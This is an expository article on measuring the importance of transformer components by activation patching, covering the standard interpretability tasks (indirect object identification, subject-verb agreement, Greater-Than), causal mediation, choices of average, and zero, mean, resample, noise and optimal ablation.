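# Measuring the importance of model components across input distributions

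## Components, patching and the standard test tasks

Mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine-learning research, explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Most of the work concerns language models, and much of it starts by identifying which parts contribute to a behaviour and by how much. For example, researchers might study which parts lead a model to complete "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". They usually use activation patching, which means running the model on one input, replacing what a single part computes with what the same part computes on a contrasting input, and recording how much the output changes. The average change over many pairs of inputs measures the part's importance to the behaviour. Researchers then rank the parts and keep the most important ones, with the connections between them, as a candidate explanation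 called a circuit.

### The transformer as a graph

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, uses them to mix information from those positions, and writes the result to the current position. An MLP works on each position separately.

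All of these parts work on a shared running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position has its own stream, which starts as the token's vector. Every head and MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function normalises the logits into probabilities for the next token. If two logits differ by d, the token with the higher logit is e^d times as probable as the other.

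A *component* is any part of a model whose output a researcher can intervene on, and its *activation* is its output on a particular input. Researchers can choose to treat a whole layer as one component, or a single neuron, but with neurons the number of activations becomes very large. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one 1,024-token prompt.

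The model can be treated as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an *edge* from one component to another wherever the first one's output enters the second one's input. Because all outputs pass through a common sum, every component has an edge to every component in later layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that remains the usual test subject, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, so 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the number of edges as 32,491, which can be checked by hand. Each head has separate inputs for queries and keys, which set its attention weights, and for values, which supply the content it moves. The token embedding and 13ℓ components come before layer ℓ, counting from 0, and these add up to 870 over the twelve layers. With twelve heads per layer and three inputs per head, the heads receive 36 ×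 870 = 31,320 edges. The MLPs receive 1,014 and the logits 157.

Since a head adds its output to the stream and erases nothing by default, the stream's earlier contents continue past it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that every component of a transformer therefore has a bypass, which for a head also includes the other heads in its layer. When one head's output is replaced, later components receive the replacement mixed with everything that bypassed the head, and they may respond to the mixture in ways that neither part would produce alone.

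In these terms, a circuit is a subgraph made up of the nodes or edges that together are supposed to carry out the behaviour. A circuit of nodes lists the heads that matter, while a circuit of edges also shows which heads feed into which others.

### One patch on one pair

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a carton of milk to", a competent model continues with "Mary". This prompt is the *clean input*, the one on which the behaviour occurs. The *counterfactual input*, which many papers call "corrupted", replaces the second "John" with "Sally". Nothing in the sentence now favours Mary over John as the recipient, and Hanna and colleagues, who use a nearly identical pair of prompts, describe the two names as roughly equally probable. A *metric* reduces the model's output to a single number. Here it is the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of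 "John".

Patching takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the counterfactual input and stores the activation of the chosen head. The second run, on the clean input, gives the baseline logit difference, say 3.5. The third run uses the clean input again, but the researcher replaces the head's output with the stored one and lets the rest of the model run. Suppose the logit difference is now 2.3. The *patching effect* S is the clean value minus the patched value, 3.5 − 2.3 = 1.2. In probabilities, Mary was about 33 times as likely as John before the patch and is about 10 times as likely after it. A positive S means that the head helps the behaviour on this pair. If the logit difference had risen to 4.0, S would be −0.5, which would mean that the head makes the right answer less likely relative to the wrong one.

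To score another head, the researcher keeps the first two runs and repeats the third. Overwriting the head's output doesn't affect earlier components, which have already run, but later components recompute from the altered stream. S therefore includes both the head's direct effect on the logits and its indirect effect through later components. Patching an edge separates these effects. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) replaced the output that the layer 10 MLP sends directly to the logits. The attention heads and MLP of layer 11 still received its ordinary output, so any change in the metric came only from the direct connection.

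Activation patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that process which leader is named. Components that represent that the answer should be a country have much the same activation on both prompts, so patching them has little effect, even if they are essential to the model's answer.

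Vaidyanathan and colleagues call patching a counterfactual activation into a clean run the current default. Explanations of the method often do the reverse, restoring clean activations in a counterfactual run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) and *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, both take this approach.

### Indirect object identification

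The sentence about Mary and John belongs to the best-studied task in the field, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. In each prompt, the subject's name (S) appears twice and the indirect object's name (IO) appears once, and the model should produce the IO name next. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. For their counterfactual prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

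A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does something close to this with 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups. In the table, S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject, and "end" is the last token of the prompt.

| Head group | Where it acts | What it does |
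|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous-token heads | The token after S1 | Copy information about the subject one position forward |
| Induction heads | S2 | Find the token after S1 by means of that copy, and give the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | End | Attend to S2 and steer the name movers away from the subject |
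| Name movers | End | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | End | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | End | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

The evidence for the individual roles is uneven. It is strong for the three name movers, which place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, these heads' output put that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers have the opposite effect, lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their account of the induction heads. Such heads normally predict that a sequence will repeat itself, but here their output seems to work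 as a pointer to a position, by a mechanism that nobody had traced at the time. The analysis also does not examine the MLPs.

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. They disabled all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads compensated. Four of these closely resemble name movers even when nothing is disabled, and the others behave in more varied ways. Patching a backup head on an ordinary prompt changes little, so a method that scores heads one at a time can miss it.

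Patching can also miss heads that are not backups. Zhang and Nanda patched single heads on 500 IOI prompts, restoring clean activations, and counted a head as detected when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean over heads. Using the logit difference, they detected both negative name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had found the full set using a finer technique that follows particular paths, and much manual inspection. Researchers still use their circuit as a reference. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) used its connection between S-inhibition heads and name movers to test whether a head's measured effect survives a change upstream.

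### Subject-verb agreement

In subject-verb agreement (SVA), the model must choose a verb form that matches the number of the subject. A clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", and its counterfactual is "The key on the cabinet". The noun nearest to the verb is singular in both prompts, so a model that matched the verb to the last noun would get the clean input wrong. Because many verbs could follow, Hanna and colleagues measure the total probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the total probability of those that do not.

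Subject-verb agreement tasks cover a range of constructions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses fifteen sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. The simplest is an article followed by a noun. In another, of the form "The authors said the pilot", the next verb must agree with "pilot", not "authors". Experiments have to determine whether one mechanism handles all of these patterns.

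Researchers have extended the task beyond GPT-2. In the open model Pythia-1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit in which a single attention head, in layer 13, moves the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches heads in several languages and correlates the resulting effect maps to see whether the languages rely on the same heads.

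### Greater-Than

Hanna, Liu and Variengien devised the third task to study simple arithmetic. The clean input has the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 41 is a sensible continuation. They drew the noun from a list of 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, and varied the century and the start year. The metric is the total probability of endings above the start year's last two digits minus the total probability of the other endings, so it runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 on 10,000 prompts.

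The counterfactual prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to "01". If a component makes endings above 41 more likely, patching in its activation from the 01 prompt will make endings above 01 more likely instead, and many of those are wrong for a war that began in 1741. Hanna, Liu and Variengien patched direct connections to the logits on 490 prompts and found the largest effects in the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 and in one head of layer 9. Further patches led back to a handful of heads that attend to the start year and pass it on. Because the MLPs do the comparison, the task complements IOI, whose published circuit consists only of attention heads.

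The three tasks are convenient for experimenters because a small model can do them easily, anyone can check the answers, and changing one word or number is enough to reverse or remove the cue. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) uses the same three tasks and cautions that measurements may behave differently on less structured reasoning tasks or open-ended text.

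### From one prompt to a behaviour

For a fixed pair of inputs, the patching effect is an exact number. It measures how much a certain head contributed to one prediction, such as "Mary" rather than "John" in a sentence about milk. Researchers usually want to make the wider claim that the head matters for identifying indirect objects, and one pair is poor evidence for that. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each of many IOI prompts, using a method that needs no patching. The circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 they depended heavily on which of the two names came first, and in Pythia-160M on smaller differences in wording.

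Comparing circuits calls for a measure of overlap, and the common one is the *Jaccard index*. For two circuits with edge sets A and B it is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two circuits have six edges each and share five. They contain seven different edges in total, so the index is 5/7, or 0.71. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. Partial overlap scores lower than the percentage of edges shared, because the denominator includes the unshared edges of both circuits. Two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score only one third. The index also treats all edges alike, whether their effects are large or barely above the cut-off. When Wu and colleagues computed it for circuits from individual SVA prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates split into two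 groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

Results like these are why current methods score a component over many pairs of inputs. Suppose a head's patching effects on three IOI prompts are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3. Any one of these would be a misleading description of the head's effect on the task, and the last has the opposite sign from the other two. Their mean, 0.6, at least takes account of all three. Kramár and colleagues define a behaviour as a metric and a probability distribution over pairs of inputs, and measure a component's contribution by the size of its expected effect under that distribution. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold for the distribution of prompts that produced them, so a mean over sentences in which Mary always comes first is no evidence about sentences in which John does.

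## Defining importance as an average effect

Averaging patching effects over many pairs of inputs adapts a method from medical statistics called causal mediation analysis. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. The drug can therefore act on the disease both directly and through the aspirin. Aspirin is the *mediator*, an intermediate variable that carries part of an effect, and that part is the *indirect effect*.

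The two routes are hard to separate in people. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends time both on and off the drug, cannot separate them without special assumptions. The most common method, adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, can give biased answers.

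Pearl supplied a definition of the indirect effect that also holds in nonlinear systems. A doctor withholds the drug from a patient but gives the patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken under treatment. Any change in the outcome must then come through the aspirin. Let u be the patient, x* no treatment, x treatment, and Z(x, u) the amount of aspirin that the patient takes under x. The indirect effect for this patient is

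NIE(u) = Y(x*, Z(x, u)) − Y(x*, Z(x*, u))

where Y is the outcome and NIE stands for natural indirect effect. The average of NIE(u) over all patients is the indirect effect in the population. In practice nobody can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating that patient, who then no longer counts as untreated. Pearl could therefore estimate the average only under further assumptions about the causes at work.

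Neural networks remove this obstacle, because a researcher can run the same model on the same sentence any number of times and overwrite any activation. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this to study gender bias, with sentences in place of patients and neurons or attention heads in place of aspirin. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they used activation patching, which here means keeping the sentence about the nurse but setting the neuron to the value it has in the sentence about the man. They averaged the effect over 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions.

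In a second experiment, on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Vig and colleagues found that patching ten heads of GPT-2 small had as large an effect as patching all 144. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history and survey of the field, credit them with popularising causal methods in interpretability. Other researchers had already forced individual neurons on or off to see the effect, but Vig and colleagues gave every neuron and head an importance score.

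They divided each change by the ratio on the unaltered sentence to get a proportional score, since that ratio varied greatly between sentences. This gives the most weight to sentences where the ratio starts small. For example, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 1, while a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 scores 0.1. The definitions that follow use plain differences.

### The effect on one pair and its expectation

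Let M(e, x) be the activation of component e on input x, and let Y(x, m) be the metric when the model runs on x with that activation set to m. For a clean input x and a counterfactual input x′, the patching effect is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M(e, x)) − Y(x, M(e, x′))

The effect here is the clean value minus the patched value, as in the example of Mary and John. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the same order. Méloux and colleagues subtract the clean value from the patched one, which reverses the sign of every effect. Kramár and colleagues also subtract the clean value from the patched one, but their metric is a loss (the negative log probability of the right answer), so a helpful component still has a positive effect.

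Another difference is that S holds the clean input fixed, while Pearl's formula keeps the patient untreated. Some statisticians call Pearl's version the "pure" indirect effect and reserve "natural" for the other.

The *population importance* of a component is the expected value of S:

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from D

D is a joint distribution over pairs of clean and counterfactual inputs because the counterfactual usually depends on the clean input. Drawing the two independently would mean patching between sentences that differ in far more than the feature under study.

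Because expectation is linear, μ(e) also equals the average metric on clean runs minus the average metric on patched runs. This is how much the model's average score would fall if the researcher patched e on every pair. On IOI, for example, patching a head with μ = 0.6 on every pair would lower GPT-2 small's mean logit difference from 3.56 to 2.96.

Méloux and colleagues give this definition in their 2026 paper and call it a standard statistical idea that interpretability researchers rarely state explicitly. Kramár and colleagues had used the same expectation two years earlier, but took its absolute value, c(e) = |μ(e)|, because they were more interested in how much a component matters than in whether it helps or hurts.

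### Estimand, estimator and selection rule

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, define an *estimand* as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. An *estimator* is a procedure that approximates the estimand from data. Here the estimand is μ(e), and the obvious estimator is the mean over a sample of n pairs:

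μ̂(e) = (1/n) Σ S(e, xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

To get a circuit, a researcher also needs a *selection rule* that decides which components to keep, such as "the 26 highest scores" or "every score above 0.5". Méloux and colleagues write the circuit as C = A({μ̂(e)}, Λ), where A is the rule and Λ its settings.

The estimate, the choice of input distribution and the cut-off can each go wrong in a different way. Suppose two heads have μ of 0.52 and 0.48, and the rule keeps heads above 0.5. A sample that puts them at 0.49 and 0.51 reverses the decision, although each estimate is only 0.03 off. A larger sample will usually correct this. It won't help a researcher who wants to know which heads track names in ordinary prose but has averaged over IOI templates, because the estimate will converge to the average effect on those templates. A larger sample also doesn't justify putting the cut-off at 0.5.

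Joshi and colleagues want papers to state their estimand. Otherwise, they argue, words such as "circuit" and "mechanism" refer to different quantities in different papers, and readers cannot compare the results. They also argue that a patching experiment justifies a claim about how an intervention changes a metric over the prompts tested, but not a claim to have found the one place in the model where the behaviour happens.

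Méloux and colleagues point out that a circuit may be *non-identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data would not distinguish it from other circuits that meet the same criteria. μ does not have this problem, because once the distribution and the metric are fixed, a researcher can compute S for any pair, and S has only one mean. But knowing μ exactly for every component would still not determine which set of components should be called the circuit.

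### Mean, absolute value or median

Researchers have at least four ways to reduce a component's effects to one number: the mean, the absolute value of the mean, the mean of the absolute values, and the median. The table applies them to four invented components.

| Component | Effect on each pair | Mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of absolute values | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 on half the pairs, −1 on the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
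| B | 0.2 on every pair | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | +2 on one pair in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 on every pair | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The mean and the absolute value of the mean are both larger for B than for A, but the mean of absolute values is five times as large for A as for B. Patching A on every pair would change each prediction by one unit but leave the model's average score unchanged. Which component is more important depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the model's average performance or its individual outputs.

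A rule that keeps the components with the highest signed means would drop component D, although D has the largest consistent effect of the four. The same would happen to the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, for which Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured average effects of −1.25 and −0.83. One of the ordinary name movers, head 9 in layer 9, scored only +0.29 but still placed 12th of 144 heads in a signed ranking. Ranking by absolute value would put both negative heads above it. Both belong to the published circuit, so a purely signed ranking cannot recover the full circuit.

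The median is 0 for C, because C does nothing on most pairs. The median is insensitive to a few outlier prompts, but it also misses a component that matters only on a minority of inputs. A has no unique median, because any number between −1 and +1 splits its effects equally, and 0 is only the conventional choice. In a sample of 101 pairs, the median would be either +1 or −1, depending on which sign came up more often.

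The choice between mean and median can also change real circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran one gradient-based method twice on the Greater-Than task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, summing each edge's scores over inputs in one run and taking their median in the other. The sum, which ranks edges exactly as the mean does, gave a circuit of 16 edges, and the median gave one of 10. Their Jaccard indices with a third circuit of 28 edges were 0.571 and 0.086, respectively, so the third circuit contains all 16 edges of the sum circuit but only 3 of the median circuit's 10. The sum and median circuits therefore share at most 3 edges, for a Jaccard index of at most 0.13. Yet each circuit's output disagreed with the full model's on 20% of inputs, so this test gives no reason to prefer either summary.

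### When the estimator has a different target

Kramár and colleagues define contribution as the absolute value of the mean effect, but their gradient-based scores are means of absolute values. They chose this because their gradient method only approximates each effect, and they worry that positive and negative estimates from different pairs could wrongly cancel and hide an important component.

To see how often real effects cancel, they define a cancellation ratio for each component:

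cancellation ratio = 1 − |ΣS| / Σ|S|

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For a head with effects of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3 on three prompts, the sum is 1.8 and the sum of absolute values is 2.4, so the ratio is 0.25. Kramár and colleagues report that cancellation is frequent across IOI prompts, but they did not test how many components their choice of average keeps from being overlooked.

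The mean of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the mean, so it tends to overstate a component's contribution as the paper defines it. This does limited harm in the paper's procedure, which uses the gradient scores only to decide which components to check first, then measures those components by actual patching. Component A would rank near the top of the list, and checking it would waste some computation before showing that its contribution is zero. A researcher who built a circuit directly from the scores would keep A, and would have changed the definition of importance without saying so.

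Taking absolute values first also turns error into apparent importance. Suppose a component has no effect on any pair, but the approximation adds an error to each estimate, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average to zero, but their absolute values average √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the component scores four times as high as component B would if measured without error. With the same errors added, B scores 0.81, which makes the two almost impossible to tell apart. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the component with no effect would score 1.60.

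More data does not solve this, because the mean of absolute values settles at 0.80 however many pairs are averaged. If the researcher averages first and then takes the absolute value, the useless component's expected score is 0.80/√n, which is 0.08 for 100 pairs. B's expected score is then 0.20, so the two can be distinguished. Real approximation errors may not be normally distributed or average to zero, but any error that varies from pair to pair raises the mean of absolute values in a similar way.

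Exact patching has no approximation error, so a mean absolute effect of 0.80 measured that way would reflect real effects that vary in sign. With gradient scores, the same value could come from real effects or from approximation error. Reporting the signed mean alongside it helps only partly, because the signed mean can be zero in both cases. Checking a few pairs by exact patching would show which is the cause.

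Signs cause similar trouble when researchers add up scores over components instead of inputs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports how many components it takes to account for 90% of a single prediction, using each component's direct contribution to the output. The count is tens of components when the total is the net sum of signed contributions, but tens of thousands, or half of all the components in the model, when the total is the sum of absolute values. Positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and in the median prediction the opposing contributions were twenty times as large as the net result. A claim that a behaviour is "sparse", meaning that a few components account for most of it, therefore means little unless the reader knows which total was used.

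### What an average hides

All of these summaries discard information about which inputs produced the effect. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a LessWrong post, describes how this can mislead researchers. If an intervention raises a metric on one dataset and has no effect on another, the average over the pooled datasets still goes up, so the intervention appears to raise the metric across the whole pool.

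The author had come across the problem twice. The first case was a sparse autoencoder feature, a direction in a model's activations that a separately trained network picks out as potentially meaningful. The feature seemed important to the IOI task when averaged over all prompts, but it was active only in those known as BABA, where the subject's name comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a carton of milk to". The second case was steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. On a set of questions about gun rights, stronger steering raised the average smoothly, but the effect varied widely between questions, and on a considerable fraction of them steering pushed the model the wrong way.

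"Illusion" is a slightly harsh word for the first case. If the feature has an effect of 0.8 on BABA prompts and 0 on the others, and the two types are equally common, its mean effect over all the prompts is indeed 0.4. The mistake is to assume that the feature has this effect on each prompt. The steering case matters more in practice, because someone who relies on the average would make the model behave worse on some questions while believing that the intervention works.

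One commenter replied that the same weakness affects any explanation computed from a model's behaviour on a chosen dataset, including Shapley values and partial dependence plots, two older ways of measuring how much an input variable matters. When another asked what researchers should do about it, the author suggested reporting the variance of the effects along with their mean, but warned that a high variance has several possible causes and is hard to interpret by itself.

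A small example bears out the warning. The BABA feature has a mean effect of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A second feature could have the same mean and standard deviation with its effects scattered around 0.4 on both types of prompt. To tell them apart, a researcher has to group the prompts by type and split the variance:

Var(S) = variance of the group means + average variance within groups

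The BABA feature has group means of 0.8 and 0, and all of its variance lies between the groups, whereas nearly all of the second feature's variance lies within them. The post's author had used a similar method on steering vectors to measure how much of the variance a suspected irrelevant factor explained.

This works only if the researcher has a good idea of which groups to compare. The author warns in the replies that trying many factors "looks like p-hacking", which means running tests until one comes out significant. With twenty independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The same objection applies to removing awkward prompts until the variance is low. Name order is a safer choice because it is part of how the IOI prompts are built, and a researcher can commit to checking it before seeing any results.

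### Is importance a random variable?

Méloux and colleagues make a stronger claim, also based on variation between inputs. They conclude from their experiments that a component's causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". Whether this is right depends on which quantity "causal effect" refers to.

S is an exact number for a given pair of inputs, and becomes a random variable only when the researcher draws the pair at random. Méloux and colleagues are right that S then varies, often by a lot. But its expectation, μ, is a constant, just as the average height of people in a country on a given day is one number even though their heights vary.

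Méloux and colleagues define μ as the target of circuit discovery, but they later write that the "fundamental estimand" is a random variable, which describes S and contradicts their definition. The sample mean μ̂ is also random, since it varies from sample to sample, but it becomes more precise as the sample grows. If the standard deviation of S is half its mean, which they found to be common for exactly patched edges, the mean of 100 independent pairs has a standard error of only 5% of μ.

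There is no sampling error when a distribution is small enough to measure in full. Kramár and colleagues built an IOI distribution from one template and six names. Each pair uses three different names, and their order matters, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible pairs. Patching a head on all of them gives its μ exactly. For claims about other names and wordings, however, these 120 pairs are a non-random sample from a larger population.

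The claim is still right that μ depends on the distribution of pairs and the metric as well as on the component. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues made counterfactuals by adding random noise to the token vectors, and the resulting circuits changed with the strength of the noise. They acknowledge that changing the strength changes the experimental question. Each strength has its own μ, so a head can be important at one strength and negligible at another even if the researcher measures both values without error.

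## Choosing the replacement activation and the output measure

The definition of μ leaves two choices open: which activation replaces the clean one, and which metric registers the change. So far the replacement has come from a counterfactual input, but researchers also use zeros, averages, noise and fitted constants. *Ablation* is the general word for replacing an activation in order to disable a component. Kramár and colleagues point out that a definition based on pairs of inputs excludes zeros and averages, because the component may never produce those values. They add that a definition based on distributions of activation values is also possible. In the notation used so far, it would be

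μ_q(e) = E[Y(x, M(e, x)) − Y(x, a)], with x drawn from the clean inputs and a from q(a | x)

where q is the rule that supplies the replacement a. Each rule defines a different importance score, and a head can rank high on one and low on another.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways a replacement can harm the model. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later components need. *Spoofing* inserts false information. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or the false information may contradict what other components supply and produce a mixture unlike anything in training. Researchers who want to know what a component contributes usually care only about deletion, but every common replacement also causes some spoofing.

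### Zeros, averages and other prompts

*Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero. For a head, this measures how the model would perform if the head added nothing to the residual stream. It removes both the information the output carries about the input and any part of the output that is the same on every input. If a head always adds the same vector and later layers have adapted to it, zeroing the head could hurt performance a lot, even though its output carries no information about the input.

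*Mean ablation* avoids this by replacing the component's output with its average over the task's prompts. This removes only the variation between prompts, so the score measures how much the behaviour depends on that variation. The average may still be an unusual value. If a head writes +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its mean is 0, which later layers may never have received. The average also depends on the sample of prompts used to compute it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that, by the usual measure, the IOI circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour more closely as this sample grew.

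*Resample ablation* replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt drawn at random from the same task. In the mediation formula, this means drawing x and x′ independently. The replacement is always an output the component actually produces, but it carries information from the other prompt. For example, a name mover head's output from a sentence about Alice and Bob will promote "Alice" in a sentence about Mary and John. The score therefore measures the effect of losing the head's information about the original prompt, plus the harm done by adding the wrong names.

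If the metric were a linear function of the activation, resampling and mean ablation would give the same average effect. With a curved metric they differ by approximately

μ_resample − μ_mean ≈ −½ E[tr(HΣ)]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, taken at the mean, Σ is the covariance of the component's outputs, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. When the metric curves downwards around the mean, resampling does more harm. Tests of the IOI circuit fit this pattern. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared the two, resampling everything outside the circuit gave lower scores than replacing it with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes, not for edges.

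A *matched counterfactual* comes from a prompt that differs from the clean one in a chosen respect, so the score measures the component's contribution to that difference. The exact wording of this prompt matters a great deal. Zhang and Nanda found only one of the three name movers when they changed the second occurrence of the subject's name, but almost every technique they tried found all three when they changed the first two names instead. The first change affects which name the model should select, while the second changes the names themselves, which the name movers copy.

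Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the task itself in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the counterfactual swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than simply producing the indirect object. The distance between the activations on the original and counterfactual prompts also affects how much of a component's score depends on the state of other components.

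According to Li and Janson, matched prompts have two other drawbacks. The two prompts need nearly the same tokens in the same positions, which is easy to arrange for IOI but may be impossible for broader behaviours. The counterfactual prompt also shares most of its words with the clean prompt, so the replacement activation can carry useful information about the clean prompt, making the ablation only partial.

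Wang and colleagues combined two of these ideas in their original study of IOI by replacing each head's output with its average over their three-name counterfactual prompts. This average keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the sentence pattern.

### Gaussian noise

In 2022, Meng and colleagues popularised a method that needs no second prompt. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", runs the model, and uses this run as the counterfactual. The noise usually has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The scores show which components carry information from those tokens. But noise of this size obscures everything about the tokens, including the fact that they name a landmark, and gives the model vectors that correspond to no word.

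In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda found that when they swapped the second subject name for the indirect object's, the name movers behaved as usual, with the two names' roles reversed. When they used noise instead, the name movers split their attention between the names. The indirect object's share fell from 0.58 to 0.26, and the subject's name received 0.21. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the lost logit difference after a name swap but only 49% of it after noise. One duplicate-token head also appeared to harm performance under noise, although it helps on ordinary prompts.

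The choice also affected a well-known result about factual recall. Meng and colleagues had found that restoring MLP layers in the early-middle part of GPT-2 XL had a strong effect, with a clear peak. Zhang and Nanda found that this peak was two to five times as high when they used noise as when they swapped one landmark for another. They did not call the peak an illusion, and swapping gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. Their evidence against noise is strongest for IOI, because other experiments had already established what the heads do there.

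Méloux and colleagues found that their circuits changed with the amplitude of the noise. In GPT-2 small, they varied the amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in nine steps and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index. The index's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. The peak could reflect more scatter in the index, less overlap on average, or both. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the coefficient is 0.1 if the index averages 0.8 and 0.16 if it averages 0.5. Méloux and colleagues recommend sweeping the amplitude instead of relying on a single value.

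### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own method asks how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They argue that this question has one correct answer. The researcher may change only the component's output, and the replacement must be statistically independent of the input so that it carries no information about it. Li and Janson call any such replacement a *total ablation*, and zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. If one total ablation does more harm than another, the missing information cannot explain the difference, because both remove all of it. They conclude that the right measure is the smallest harm that a total ablation can achieve.

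To find it, they replace the component's output with the constant

a* = argmin_a E[L(f(x, a), f(x))]

where f(x) is the full model's output, f(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are. The component's importance is the expected loss at a*.

A random replacement cannot have a lower expected loss than this constant. If three possible replacements have expected losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, choosing among them at random gives an average loss of 0.53, while always using the third gives 0.2. Li and Janson call their method "canonical" because no total ablation has a lower loss. By their reasoning, the extra 0.33 from choosing at random comes entirely from spoofing.

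No formula gives the replacement activation a*, so it is found by starting from the mean activation and adjusting it by gradient descent. The methods were then compared on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification (IOI) prompts.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
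|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
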